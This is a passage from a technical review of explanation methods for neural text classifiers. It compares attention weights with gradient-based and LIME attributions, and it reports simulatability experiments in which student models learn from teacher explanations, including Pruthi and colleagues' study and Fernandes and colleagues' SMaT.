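| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

On the LSTM, attention is the outlier, as Jain and Wallace found. On DistilBERT, almost no two methods agree, not even two that approximate the same quantity. Low agreement with integrated gradients is weak evidence against attention if LIME agrees with integrated gradients even less. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference input. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, which made integrated gradients perform badly in the planted-token tests of Bastings and colleagues.

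They add that τ can be low even when two maps look alike. For a sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial, most of the maps highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average τ was 0.01. Their third objection is that expecting agreement assumes there is one ideal ranking, when a model's behaviour might support several. Rank correlation is therefore a poor test of attention, but these arguments are not evidence that attention is faithful. Neely and colleagues recommend having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

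### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether a prediction would change if the network attended to different words. In one negative review, the LSTM's attention fell heavily on "waste". They randomly shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the output typically changed by 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same, and found a set that concentrated on "was" instead. They found such alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, probably because a few specific words reveal the diagnosis and the network has to attend to them.

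Alternatives like these are easy to find when the vectors that the attention layer combines carry similar information. If every position's vector pushes the output towards "negative" by the same amount, any set of weights gives the same prediction. An LSTM comes close to this case when it spreads the sentiment of "waste" across neighbouring positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute this second test. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, then changed them by hand separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that many combinations of weights will unsurprisingly give the same result when an average film review has 179 weights and the output is a single number. They also object that attention may offer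 an explanation without being the only one.

Their own adversary is a complete model, trained to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. Its loss for each text is

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original $b$, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance. On film reviews, one adversary matched the original's performance while its attention differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the hand-made weights had exaggerated how easily this happens. They also trained the original network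 from eight random starting points. For some texts the attention weights already varied widely between these ordinary runs, so a large difference is not always a sign of manipulation.

Another of their tests comes close to a student experiment. They took a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours and forced it to combine the words using weights from elsewhere. These are its scores on film reviews, using F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1:

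| Source of the weights | F1 |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.863 |
| Weights the simple network learned itself | 0.888 |
| Weights from the LSTM's attention | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped a second, simple network and the adversary's hurt it, so two teachers with nearly identical predictions can provide attention maps of very different value. However, the simple network also received the weights at test time, and Wiegreffe and Pinter scored it against the true labels. The LSTM had read the whole text before computing the weights, so they could give the simple network information it had no other way to obtain. A student that must predict without explanations would not have this information.

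Attention may also matter too little in these classifiers for the dispute to settle much. Making all the weights equal lowered the LSTM's F1 only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later tests for this reason. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) objects for the same reason to drawing general conclusions from text classification. In a transformer, by contrast, information moves between positions only through attention, so results from LSTMs may not apply. But Lopardo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a transformer learned topics almost optimally with equal attention weights, because other parts of the network compensated.

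### Removing what the network attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention identifies the important vectors at the attention layer itself, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten categories.

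Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in their networks that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the label for between 84 and 90 percent of texts. They then removed vectors in ranked order, highest first, until the label changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every network that mixed information between positions before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

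This gradient measures how the output would change if a vector received slightly more weight, which depends on what the vector contains. The size of the attention weight does not provide that information. The three gradient methods for input words compute a different gradient, so the result does not show that they beat attention.

Serrano and Smith also varied how far the network mixes information across words before applying attention. Networks that read the whole text with a recurrent layer often kept their predicted label until most of the vectors were removed. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words changed their label much sooner, and networks without any mixing changed it sooner still. In the networks without mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Attention weights are therefore most informative when each position still represents its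 own word, which is least true in the last layer of a deep transformer.

### What attention weights leave out

Lopardo and colleagues replaced experiments with algebra. They analysed a transformer reduced to one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output. The text is positive if the output is above zero. For a single head, the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_t \alpha_t\,W_\ell v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight that the classification token gives to position $t$, $v_t$ is the value there, and $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer. The number $W_\ell v_t$ is the effect of a token's value on the output, and it can be positive, negative or zero. An attention explanation reports $\alpha_t$ and ignores $W_\ell v_t$.

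Their main theorem gives the gradient with respect to a token's embedding $e_t$. For one head it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\Big[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big(W_\ell v_t-f(x)\big)\,W_k^\top q\Big]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query of the classification token. With several heads, the full gradient is the average of such expressions. The first term in the brackets reflects the fact that changing a token's embedding changes its value. The second reflects the change in its key, which draws more or less attention to the token. This matters only if the token's effect differs from the weighted average of all the tokens' effects, which is the output $f(x)$.

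The expression is a multiple of $\alpha_t$, so gradient L2 is the attention weight times a factor that varies between tokens. This partly explains why gradients and attention often pick the same words. Lopardo and colleagues say that the link holds for the L1 length of the gradient (the sum of absolute values) but not for L2. With a single head, however, it holds for both, because multiplying a vector by $\alpha_t$ multiplies both lengths by $\alpha_t$.

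Gradient × input has a simple form here too. Taking the dot product with $e_t$ gives

$$\alpha_t\big[W_\ell v_t+a_t\,(W_\ell v_t-f(x))\big]$$

where $a_t$ is the token's attention logit. Three words with invented logits and effects show how this can differ from attention:

| Word | Logit | Attention weight | Effect of its value | Contribution to the output | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
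| movie | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| disappointed | 0 | 0.21 | −3 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| interesting | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The output is −0.42, so the label is negative. Attention ranks "movie" first, although that word's value has no effect on the output. It also gives "disappointed" and "interesting" the same score, although they push the output in opposite directions. Gradient × input identifies "disappointed" as the main reason for the label. It gives "movie" a positive score because attention to "movie" leaves less for "disappointed".

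LIME also takes values and the final layer into account. Lopardo and colleagues show that, for long texts, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to the difference between $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$ and the same quantity for the unknown-word token that replaces the word in LIME's altered texts. In their example review, all methods gave "questionable" a high score, but both attention maps ranked "popular" highest.

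The gradient formulas are exact only for this small model, which has one layer, no residual connections and no further nonlinear steps. In a deeper network, such as the 12-layer teacher of Fernandes and colleagues, the weights in later layers apply to vectors that already mix information from several tokens, and a token can affect the output by many routes. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME scores and average first-layer attention was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. One review is not enough to establish how closely the two agree in deeper networks. At any depth, though, attention weights are positive, so they cannot show whether a token counts for or against a class.

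Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, had already argued that developers who want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction should prefer saliency methods, such as gradients, to attention. These developers need a faithful explanation, and gradients take into account the whole calculation from the embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one point along the way. They add that convenience is a weak reason to use attention, since computing the gradient needs only one line of code and the extra pass through the network takes little compute.

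They do not claim that saliency methods are always reliable, and they call a list of word scores an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They also limit their conclusion to that goal and user. Attention may be useful for other purposes, and they cite a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. A student model learning a teacher's behaviour from a few hundred or thousand reviews also has a different purpose. It may benefit from attention weights that identify roughly the right words, even if they don't show whether each word raises or lowers the output, or by exactly how much.

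## How did the first large comparison work, and which explanations helped students most?

Attention explanations helped students most in the first large comparison, and integrated gradients usually came second. Gradient L2 and gradient × input did little for BERT students but clearly helped an older, weaker kind of student. Pruthi and colleagues posted the study in December 2020 with five explanation methods and two BERT students, and published a larger version in 2022 with seven methods and four students. People in Hase and Bansal's earlier tests had studied only 16 or 32 examples, and many of the differences between methods were too small to distinguish from chance. A student model can train on thousands of examples, which makes smaller differences measurable.

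### The teacher and the students

The teacher is BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard sizes of BERT. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on the training half of IMDb, a collection of positive and negative film reviews. The trained model labels 93.5 percent of unseen reviews correctly.

The students learn from reviews in the other half, which the teacher has never seen. A large network usually gets nearly every label right on its own training texts, so its outputs on those texts would add little to the true labels. It makes mistakes on new reviews, and a student can try to predict those mistakes.

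The four students are another BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, and two BiLSTMs (LSTMs that read the text in both directions), one with an attention layer and one without. The BiLSTMs lack BERT's pretraining, so they have much more to learn from the reviews. With 1,000 teacher labels and no explanations, the BERT-base student matches the teacher on 91.5 percent of test reviews and the BiLSTM with attention on 78.2 percent.

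### Top-k selection

The seven methods are gradient L2, gradient × input, integrated gradients, attention, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer conductance. Layer conductance extends integrated gradients to units inside the network, measuring how much of the total change in output passes through each one. Pruthi and colleagues applied it to the teacher's first layer and combined the results into one score per token.

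The methods score tokens on different scales, and only some produce negative scores. To put the scores in one format, the experimenters sorted the tokens of each review by score and marked the top 10 percent. They chose 10 percent because people who highlighted film reviews for an earlier project had marked about that share of the words. This top-k selection gives the student a one for each marked token and a zero for every other token.

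Top-k selection also sets the same limit on how much information each explanation can carry. There are about 10²⁷ ways to mark 20 tokens in a 200-token review, so one highlight can carry up to 90 bits, while a two-category label carries at most one. A student could therefore learn far more per review from a useful explanation than from the label. Randomly chosen tokens have the same limit but carry no information about the teacher.

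When only the top 10 percent of tokens are marked, the student cannot tell the most important marked token from the least important. In a separate test, Pruthi and colleagues gave students the full list of attention weights. This raised accuracy over marking the top 10 percent by 0.9 points with 500 training reviews, but by only 0.1 with 2,000. The information lost by marking only the top tokens therefore matters mainly when there are few training reviews.

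The paper leaves unclear two choices that could affect the scores. It specifies an all-zero reference for DeepLIFT but describes the one for integrated gradients only as "a starting reference point". In the planted-token tests of Bastings and colleagues, a zero reference made integrated gradients almost indistinguishable from gradient × input. Here the two methods share only 16 percent of their top words, so either the reference was different or that result does not hold for these reviews. The appendix also does not specify which of the teacher's layers and heads supply the weights for attention explanations.

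The comparison also includes three control students. One receives no explanations, and another receives random tokens as explanations. The third receives explanations that encode the label, much like the first-word, second-word rule. They mark the first 10 percent of tokens for a positive label and the next 10 percent for a negative one.

### Attention regularization

A student needs some way to learn from marked tokens, and the experimenters tried two. Attention regularization adds a penalty to the training loss if the student attends to tokens other than the marked ones:

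$$\mathcal L=-\log p(\hat y\mid x)+\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{student}})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the teacher's label $\hat y$. In the second, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's attention and $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ is the explanation as a distribution, with equal weight on every marked token and almost none elsewhere. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

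$$\text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{student}})=\sum_j \alpha_{\text{exp},j}\,\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{exp},j}}{\alpha_{\text{student},j}}$$

Take a text of 20 tokens with two marked, so that the target weight is 0.5 on each:

| Student's attention | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 on every token | 2.30 |
| 0.40 on each marked token | 0.22 |
| 0.90 on one marked token, 0.005 on the other | 2.01 |

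The last student puts over 90 percent of its attention on marked tokens, yet its penalty is almost as large as that of the student with equal attention everywhere. Neglecting even one marked token raises the penalty sharply, so the student has to spread its attention over all of them. Wrong marks are therefore harmful, because if half the marked tokens are irrelevant, the penalty pushes half the student's attention onto them.

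For BERT students, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the attention from the classification token in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The penalty does not directly constrain attention in earlier layers.

The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, as −λ KL. In a loss to be minimized, that sign would reward the student for moving its attention away from the marked tokens. The text describes the term as reducing the divergence, so either the sign is a mistake or training maximizes the objective. Fernandes and colleagues, including Pruthi, write the same framework with a plus sign.

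### Multitask learning

The other training method does not constrain attention at all. In multitask learning, the student predicts both the teacher's label and which tokens the explanation marks:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i;\theta)+\log p(e_i\mid x_i;\phi,\theta)\big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of ones and zeros for review $i$, θ contains the parameters of the main network, which both tasks share, and φ contains the parameters used only to predict the marks. For BERT students, the part that predicts the marks is a conditional random field, a model that scores the whole sequence of marks together, so a mark on one word can make a mark on the next more or less likely. Learning to recognize the words that matter to the teacher's predictions may help the shared network represent those words better and so improve the student's label predictions.

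Multitask learning needs more data before it helps. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to predict the marks. The relative size of the two loss terms may also contribute. If a student has learned only that one token in ten carries a mark, its loss for the marks in a 200-token review is about 65, while its loss for guessing between two labels is about 0.69. Early training could then consist almost entirely of learning the marks.

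Before comparing the explanation methods, Pruthi and colleagues checked that students can benefit from good explanations. With human highlights as explanations, both training methods improved on the baseline, though multitask learning did so only with enough reviews. The researchers then randomly deleted highlights, in steps from none to all, and trained students on the rest with attention regularization. The students' accuracy fell as they deleted more highlights, with a correlation of −0.72.

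### Simulation accuracy by student

These are the simulation accuracies, in percent, for three students trained with attention regularization on 1,000 and 2,000 reviews:

| Explanation | BERT-base, 1,000 | BERT-base, 2,000 | BERT-large, 1,000 | BERT-large, 2,000 | BiLSTM with attention, 1,000 | BiLSTM with attention, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
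| Gradient L2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 85.5 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 84.6 |

Attention leads in five of the six columns. For BERT-base, it beats the baseline by 2.4 points with 1,000 reviews and 2.6 with 2,000. With 2,000 reviews, it cuts the share of reviews on which student and teacher disagree by about a third, from 7.4 to 4.8 percent.

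The gradient results depend on the student. For BERT-base, gradient L2 and gradient × input add 0.1 and 0.2 points with 1,000 reviews, but with 2,000 both leave the student slightly below the baseline. For BERT-large, the gain from gradient × input rises from 0.4 points with 1,000 reviews to 0.7 with 2,000. For the BiLSTM with attention, the gains from both methods also rise, from 0.8 to 1.8 points for gradient L2 and from 0.5 to 1.7 for gradient × input. Integrated gradients beats the baseline in every column of the table, and for the BiLSTM with 2,000 reviews it also beats attention.

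With attention explanations and 1,000 reviews, the BERT-base student agrees with the teacher on 93.9 percent of predictions. Predicting every true label correctly would give 93.5 percent, so the student must share some of the teacher's mistakes. It did not necessarily learn them from the explanations, since the baseline student also passes 93.5 percent with 4,000 reviews. Two BERT models probably tend to misclassify the same reviews.

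### From 500 to 8,000 reviews

The 2020 version covers a wider range of training set sizes for the BERT-base student. The first row below gives the baseline's accuracy, and the other rows give the change in percentage points when the student also receives explanations. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Explanation | Training method | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
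| None | labels only | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Gradient L2 | attention regularization | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Gradient × input | attention regularization | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | attention regularization | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Attention | attention regularization | +2.7 | +2.4 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Gradient L2 | multitask | −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
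| Gradient × input | multitask | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | multitask | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Attention | multitask | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.8 | +2.4 | +1.7 |

With attention regularization, gradient L2 helps slightly when there is little training data but hurts when there is more. Integrated gradients loses more than half of its advantage between 500 and 1,000 reviews and keeps about one point after that, while the gain from attention barely changes.

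With multitask learning, by contrast, every explanation in the table hurts the student at 500 reviews, and most of the gains peak at 4,000. So only some combinations of explanation and training method help most when data are scarce.

The table also shows that explanations can make up for having fewer labeled reviews. With attention explanations, the student is more accurate after training on 1,000 reviews than on 4,000 without explanations (93.9 against 93.6 percent), and more accurate with 2,000 than with 8,000 without them (95.2 against 94.9). With integrated gradients, 2,000 reviews do as well as 4,000 without explanations. These comparisons assume attention regularization.

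The smaller differences may not be reliable. Under multitask learning, the change from gradient L2 goes from −1.2 to +0.8 when the data double, and it is hard to see why the true effect would reverse. The paper's 2022 tables mark which differences from the baseline are statistically significant, but they don't show how much results varied between runs. The 2020 version concludes that LIME and the two simple gradient methods do no better than the controls. That is a fair summary of the BERT-base results, but it fits the later BiLSTM results poorly.

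Pruthi and colleagues also tested question answering, where the student reads a passage and must find the same answer as the teacher. This teacher produces its own explanations by linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage, so the experiment does not compare gradients with attention. With attention regularization, the student's F1 score rose by 2.6 points with 250 examples, 5.1 with 1,000, 1.8 with 4,000 and 0.7 with 16,000, so even very helpful explanations can add little when there are many labeled examples.

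### Do other students give the same ranking?

Multitask learning can be used with all four students, and attention regularization with the three that have attention, giving seven combinations. For each combination, Pruthi and colleagues ranked the explanations by simulation accuracy, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

The average τ over all pairs of combinations is 0.52, so two rankings agree on the order of about three quarters of the pairs of explanations. Comparing the two training methods on the same student gives an average of 0.64, ranging from 0.35 for BERT-base to 0.89 for the BiLSTM with attention. Comparing different students gives an average of 0.65 with attention regularization and 0.47 with multitask learning.

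These rankings include the three controls. The label code comes last or nearly last in most of them, which raises the agreement regardless of how the rankings order the real methods. Without the controls, the average τ recalculated from the published ranks falls from 0.52 to about 0.43.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the middle and bottom of the ranking. DeepLIFT is among the best methods for BERT-large, but with BERT-base and multitask learning it does worse than no explanation. The order of gradient L2 and gradient × input varies across combinations. Attention and integrated gradients both rank above these two methods in all seven combinations, including the one where the student has no attention layer. Attention also ranks above integrated gradients in six of the seven.

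The experimenters then tried four random combinations of batch size, learning rate, embedding size and hidden-layer size for the BiLSTM with attention, and compared the resulting rankings with each other and with the original. They report an average τ of 0.95, which would mean the rankings were almost identical.

The published ranks do not support a figure that high. For the four random settings, they give an average τ of about 0.66, using the same calculation that reproduces the paper's values for different students. Even if the original settings agreed perfectly with all four, the overall average would reach only 0.80. The best methods are still fairly stable, since attention and integrated gradients rank above the two simple gradient methods in all four settings. But layer conductance ranks first in one setting and in the middle in another.

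### Does the number of marked tokens matter?

Marking 10 percent of the tokens is a somewhat arbitrary choice, so Pruthi and colleagues also tried 5, 20 and 40 percent. These are the accuracies for BERT-base with 2,000 reviews and attention regularization, where the baseline is 92.6:

| Explanation | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Gradient × input | 92.5 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
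| Integrated gradients | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| Attention | 94.7 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

Attention is best and integrated gradients second at every percentage of tokens marked, but the gap between them is 0.6 points at 5 percent and 1.7 at 20 percent. Integrated gradients works best with few tokens marked, which suggests that its highest-scoring tokens are informative and the later ones less so. Gradient L2 is slightly above the baseline at 5 percent and two points below it at 20 percent, so whether it helps or hurts at a given training size also depends on the share of tokens marked.

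With multitask learning, attention is again best throughout. Integrated gradients is second up to 20 percent, but at 40 percent it drops to 92.1, below both the baseline and gradient L2 (93.0).

### Why the label code fails

Students do not receive explanations at test time, and the label code usually lowers their accuracy. With attention regularization, the code reduces the BERT-base student's accuracy from 91.5 to 82.8 percent with 1,000 reviews and from 92.6 to 88.3 percent with 2,000.

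The penalty draws the student's attention to the first fifth of every review, regardless of where the informative words are. To follow the code exactly, the student would also have to know the label before deciding where to attend. Multitask learning does not force attention onto those tokens, and the drop is smaller, 0.2 points with 4,000 reviews and 1.1 with 8,000.

Among the eight results for BERT students in the 2022 version, the code raised accuracy above the baseline only once, from 94.5 to 94.7 percent, for BERT-large with multitask learning and 8,000 reviews. A difference this small could easily be chance. However, the code raised the accuracy of the BiLSTM without attention at both training sizes. The design therefore resists this form of cheating well with BERT students, but not with every student.

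### Limits of the design

Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations might score higher with a different student, because the measurement depends on how the student model learns. They recommend averaging over varied students, training sizes and training methods. Attention would rank first on such an average here, but the average would hide that simple gradients help the BiLSTM more than they help BERT-base.

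In a related experiment, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) found that how a student uses explanations can also change the result (*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*). Their maps link each word of a translation to the words of the source sentence, and the researchers insert the scores directly into the student's attention calculation. With maps from one teacher, the three most useful methods included attention and a version of gradient × input applied to the last layer of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence. Integrated gradients and plain gradient × input helped less. The layer at which an experimenter takes the gradient may therefore matter as much as the formula.

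Attention did less well with a larger teacher, and for German to English its maps made translations worse under three of the four ways of inserting them. The students of Nourbakhsh and colleagues also receive the maps at test time, and in the main analysis those maps depend on the correct translation. The gains of up to 36 points in BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct translation on a 100-point scale, therefore probably reflect leaked answers as well as useful explanations. The experiment is weak evidence for how the methods would rank when students have to predict without the maps.

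The film-review experiment is also limited because all its explanations have the same format. Comparing highlights with explanations in sentences would require equalizing how much information each communicates. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares formats without solving that problem. It trains small students to imitate three larger language models that answer questions about a passage, with or without the larger model's explanation as an extra training target. Only step-by-step reasoning written by the larger model consistently improved the students. Sentences that named the most important parts of the passage helped a language model that could read them while predicting, but did not reliably help the trained students. The comparison included neither gradient nor attention explanations, and each correlation between results from reading explanations and results from training on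 them uses only six pairs.

Pruthi and colleagues also say that automated scores are hard to validate against human judgement, because people can easily judge only how plausible an explanation is. Their small study with crowdworkers found no statistically significant difference between attention, LIME and random highlights. Standard faithfulness tests, which run the teacher on reviews with words removed, agreed only partly with the rankings from the student models.

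For future work, they propose using students to improve explanations as well as to rank them. Fernandes and colleagues later did this by learning coefficients for the attention heads, and compared the resulting explanations with fixed attention and gradient explanations on the same collection of film reviews.

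## What did the later study find with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples?

In the later study, attention with learned head weights helped students most, raising their simulation accuracy on film reviews by 8 to 10 points. Gradient × input and integrated gradients helped students trained on 500 reviews but hurt those trained on 1,000. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that gradient explanations help only when training data are very scarce. The evidence for this is weak, because it consists of two results at a single training size. On another task, gradient L2 helped at every size.

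### The teacher, the students and the explanations

The teacher is the small version of ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT. Fernandes and colleagues trained it on the 25,000 reviews in the training half of IMDb, and it labels 91 percent of the test reviews correctly. They split the other half into reviews for training students, for development and for testing. They mention no other architecture for the film-review students, so these probably start from the same pretrained network as the teacher.

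The students learn through attention regularization, as in the earlier study by Pruthi and colleagues, but many details differ:

| | Earlier study, BERT students | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | BERT-base, 93.5% accurate | ELECTRA-small, 91% accurate |
| What the student receives | The top 10% of tokens, all marked equally | A score for every token |
| Student attention that should match it | From the classification token in the last layer, averaged over heads | From all positions, with a learned combination of heads |
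| Points for integrated gradients | 50 | 10 |
| Training reviews | 500 to 8,000 | 500 to 2,000 |

The later study turns the scores into a probability distribution with a softmax, without top-k selection, so scores of 2, 0 and −2 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A word that counts against the label therefore ranks below a word that has no effect. The appendix describes this step for "both" gradient-based methods, but the study uses three, so it is unclear how gradient L2 was treated.

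The student's map always comes from attention, whichever method produced the teacher's map. To match a gradient map, the student has to attend to the words with high gradient scores. It can use all its attention heads and learns how much weight to give each one, except with the "last layer" explanation, where the student also uses only its last layer.

The training loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{student}}$, again combines the loss for predicting the teacher's labels, $\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}$, with a penalty for differences between the teacher's map and the student's. The penalty's weight is 5 for attention explanations and 0.2 for gradient explanations, because Fernandes and colleagues found that smaller values worked better for gradients. A mismatch with an attention map therefore adds 25 times as much to the loss as an equally large mismatch with a gradient map.

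The later study used an all-zero reference for integrated gradients and reported that other references made little difference. In Bastings and colleagues' planted-token tests, however, changing the reference raised the success rate from 28 to 99 percent.

They trained five students with different random seeds for each combination of explanation and training size. They report the median accuracy and the interquartile range (25th to 75th percentile), which with five runs normally extends from the second-lowest to the second-highest result.

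### How SMaT learns an explanation

Fernandes and colleagues also adjust the explanation as the student learns from it, rather than keeping it fixed. They base the adjustments on how well the student then predicts the teacher on other reviews, and they leave the teacher model unchanged. They call the method Scaffold-Maximizing Training, or SMaT, after the temporary support that human teachers give to learners.

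SMaT learns one coefficient for each of the teacher's 48 attention heads, which determines how much that head contributes to the map. The coefficients are the same for every review. They all start equal, so the first maps are identical to those of the "all layers" explanation.

Internally, SMaT stores 48 unrestricted numbers, $\phi_T$, and converts them into coefficients with a function called sparsemax:

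$$\lambda_T=\arg\min_{p}\,\lVert p-\phi_T\rVert_2$$

Here $p$ can be any list of 48 non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and sparsemax picks the list closest to $\phi_T$. For three heads with stored numbers 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, sparsemax gives coefficients of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while a softmax would give 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Because sparsemax can give heads a coefficient of exactly 0, it is easy to see which heads the explanation uses.

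Training alternates between two updates. The inner update changes the student's parameters θ to reduce its loss on the training reviews, given the current explanation:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_{\text{in}}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\text{student}}(\theta,\phi_T)$$

The step size is $\eta_{\text{in}}$. The same step also updates the student's own head coefficients.

The outer update changes the explanation. SMaT first computes where one more inner step would take the student. This trial student, θ′, depends on the explanation, because a different map would have pulled it in a different direction. SMaT measures how well the trial student predicts the teacher on held-out reviews and changes the head coefficients to improve that result:

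$$\phi_T\leftarrow\phi_T-\eta_{\text{out}}\,\nabla_{\phi_T}\,\mathcal L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta'(\phi_T)},T\big)$$

It then discards the trial step and continues from the real student. Fernandes and colleagues found that training was more stable with the trial step.

A student with only one parameter, θ, and no loss for the training labels shows how the outer update works. Suppose θ is 0 and the explanation pulls it towards φ = 1, with a loss of ½(θ − φ)². The loss on held-out reviews is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the trial step moves θ to 0.1, and raising φ by 1 would move it 0.1 further. The gradient of the held-out loss with respect to φ is therefore (0.1 − 3) × 0.1 = −0.29, so the outer update raises φ. The explanation then pulls the student harder in the direction that lowers the held-out loss.

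SMaT adjusts the explanation based only on the student's next training step and never restarts the student. Training a new student from start to finish after each change would be ideal, but it would take far too much computation. The method therefore favors explanations that help with the next step, which may not be the ones that help most over a whole course of training.

In earlier work by Treviso and Martins, explainers trained for simulability sometimes learned to encode the label, for example by selecting only punctuation. Such a code would help little in SMaT, because the students receive no explanations when they are tested on held-out examples. The explainer also has little capacity to encode labels, because its 48 coefficients are the same for all reviews.

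A SMaT student with 500 training reviews also benefits indirectly from the teacher's labels on the held-out reviews, because those labels shape its explanations, whereas the fixed explanations don't use them. This advantage may be small, since SMaT has only 48 coefficients to learn, but it means the students don't learn from strictly the same data.

The paper's equations use the same symbol for the reviews in the outer update as for the test set used to score students at the end. If the two sets were the same, SMaT's results would be too high. The example in the README of the study's official code, *learning scaffold*, passes a training set and a validation set to the function that trains the explainer, which suggests that the outer update does not use the test set.

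### Results on film reviews

The table gives the median simulation accuracy in percent, with the difference from the no-explanation baseline in brackets:

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Gradient L2 | 81.66 (−0.06) | 82.98 (−0.46) | 84.78 (−0.06) |
| Gradient × input | 84.83 (+3.11) | 81.15 (−2.29) | 83.84 (−1.00) |
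| Integrated gradients | 82.99 (+1.27) | 81.79 (−1.65) | 84.20 (−0.64) |
| Attention, all layers | 83.00 (+1.28) | 85.72 (+2.28) | 90.08 (+5.24) |
| Attention, last layer | 80.91 (−0.81) | 83.15 (−0.29) | 91.47 (+6.63) |
| Attention, SMaT | 91.48 (+9.76) | 92.56 (+9.12) | 92.84 (+8.00) |

SMaT is far ahead with 500 and 1,000 training reviews. With 500, it cuts the share of reviews on which student and teacher disagree from 18.3 to 8.5 percent. That student also beats the baseline student trained on 2,000 reviews by 6.6 points. With 2,000 training reviews, attention from the last layer comes within 1.4 points of SMaT.

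The gains from fixed attention grow with the amount of data, while SMaT's gain shrinks slightly. Last-layer attention makes students worse with 500 reviews but is the best fixed explanation with 2,000. In the earlier study, the gain from attention regularization with attention explanations fell only from 2.7 points to 2.6 over the same range.

With 500 reviews, gradient × input beats attention from all layers by 1.8 points and attention from the last layer by 3.9, but with 1,000 reviews it is the worst explanation. SMaT is the only explanation in this table that beats the gradient methods at every size.

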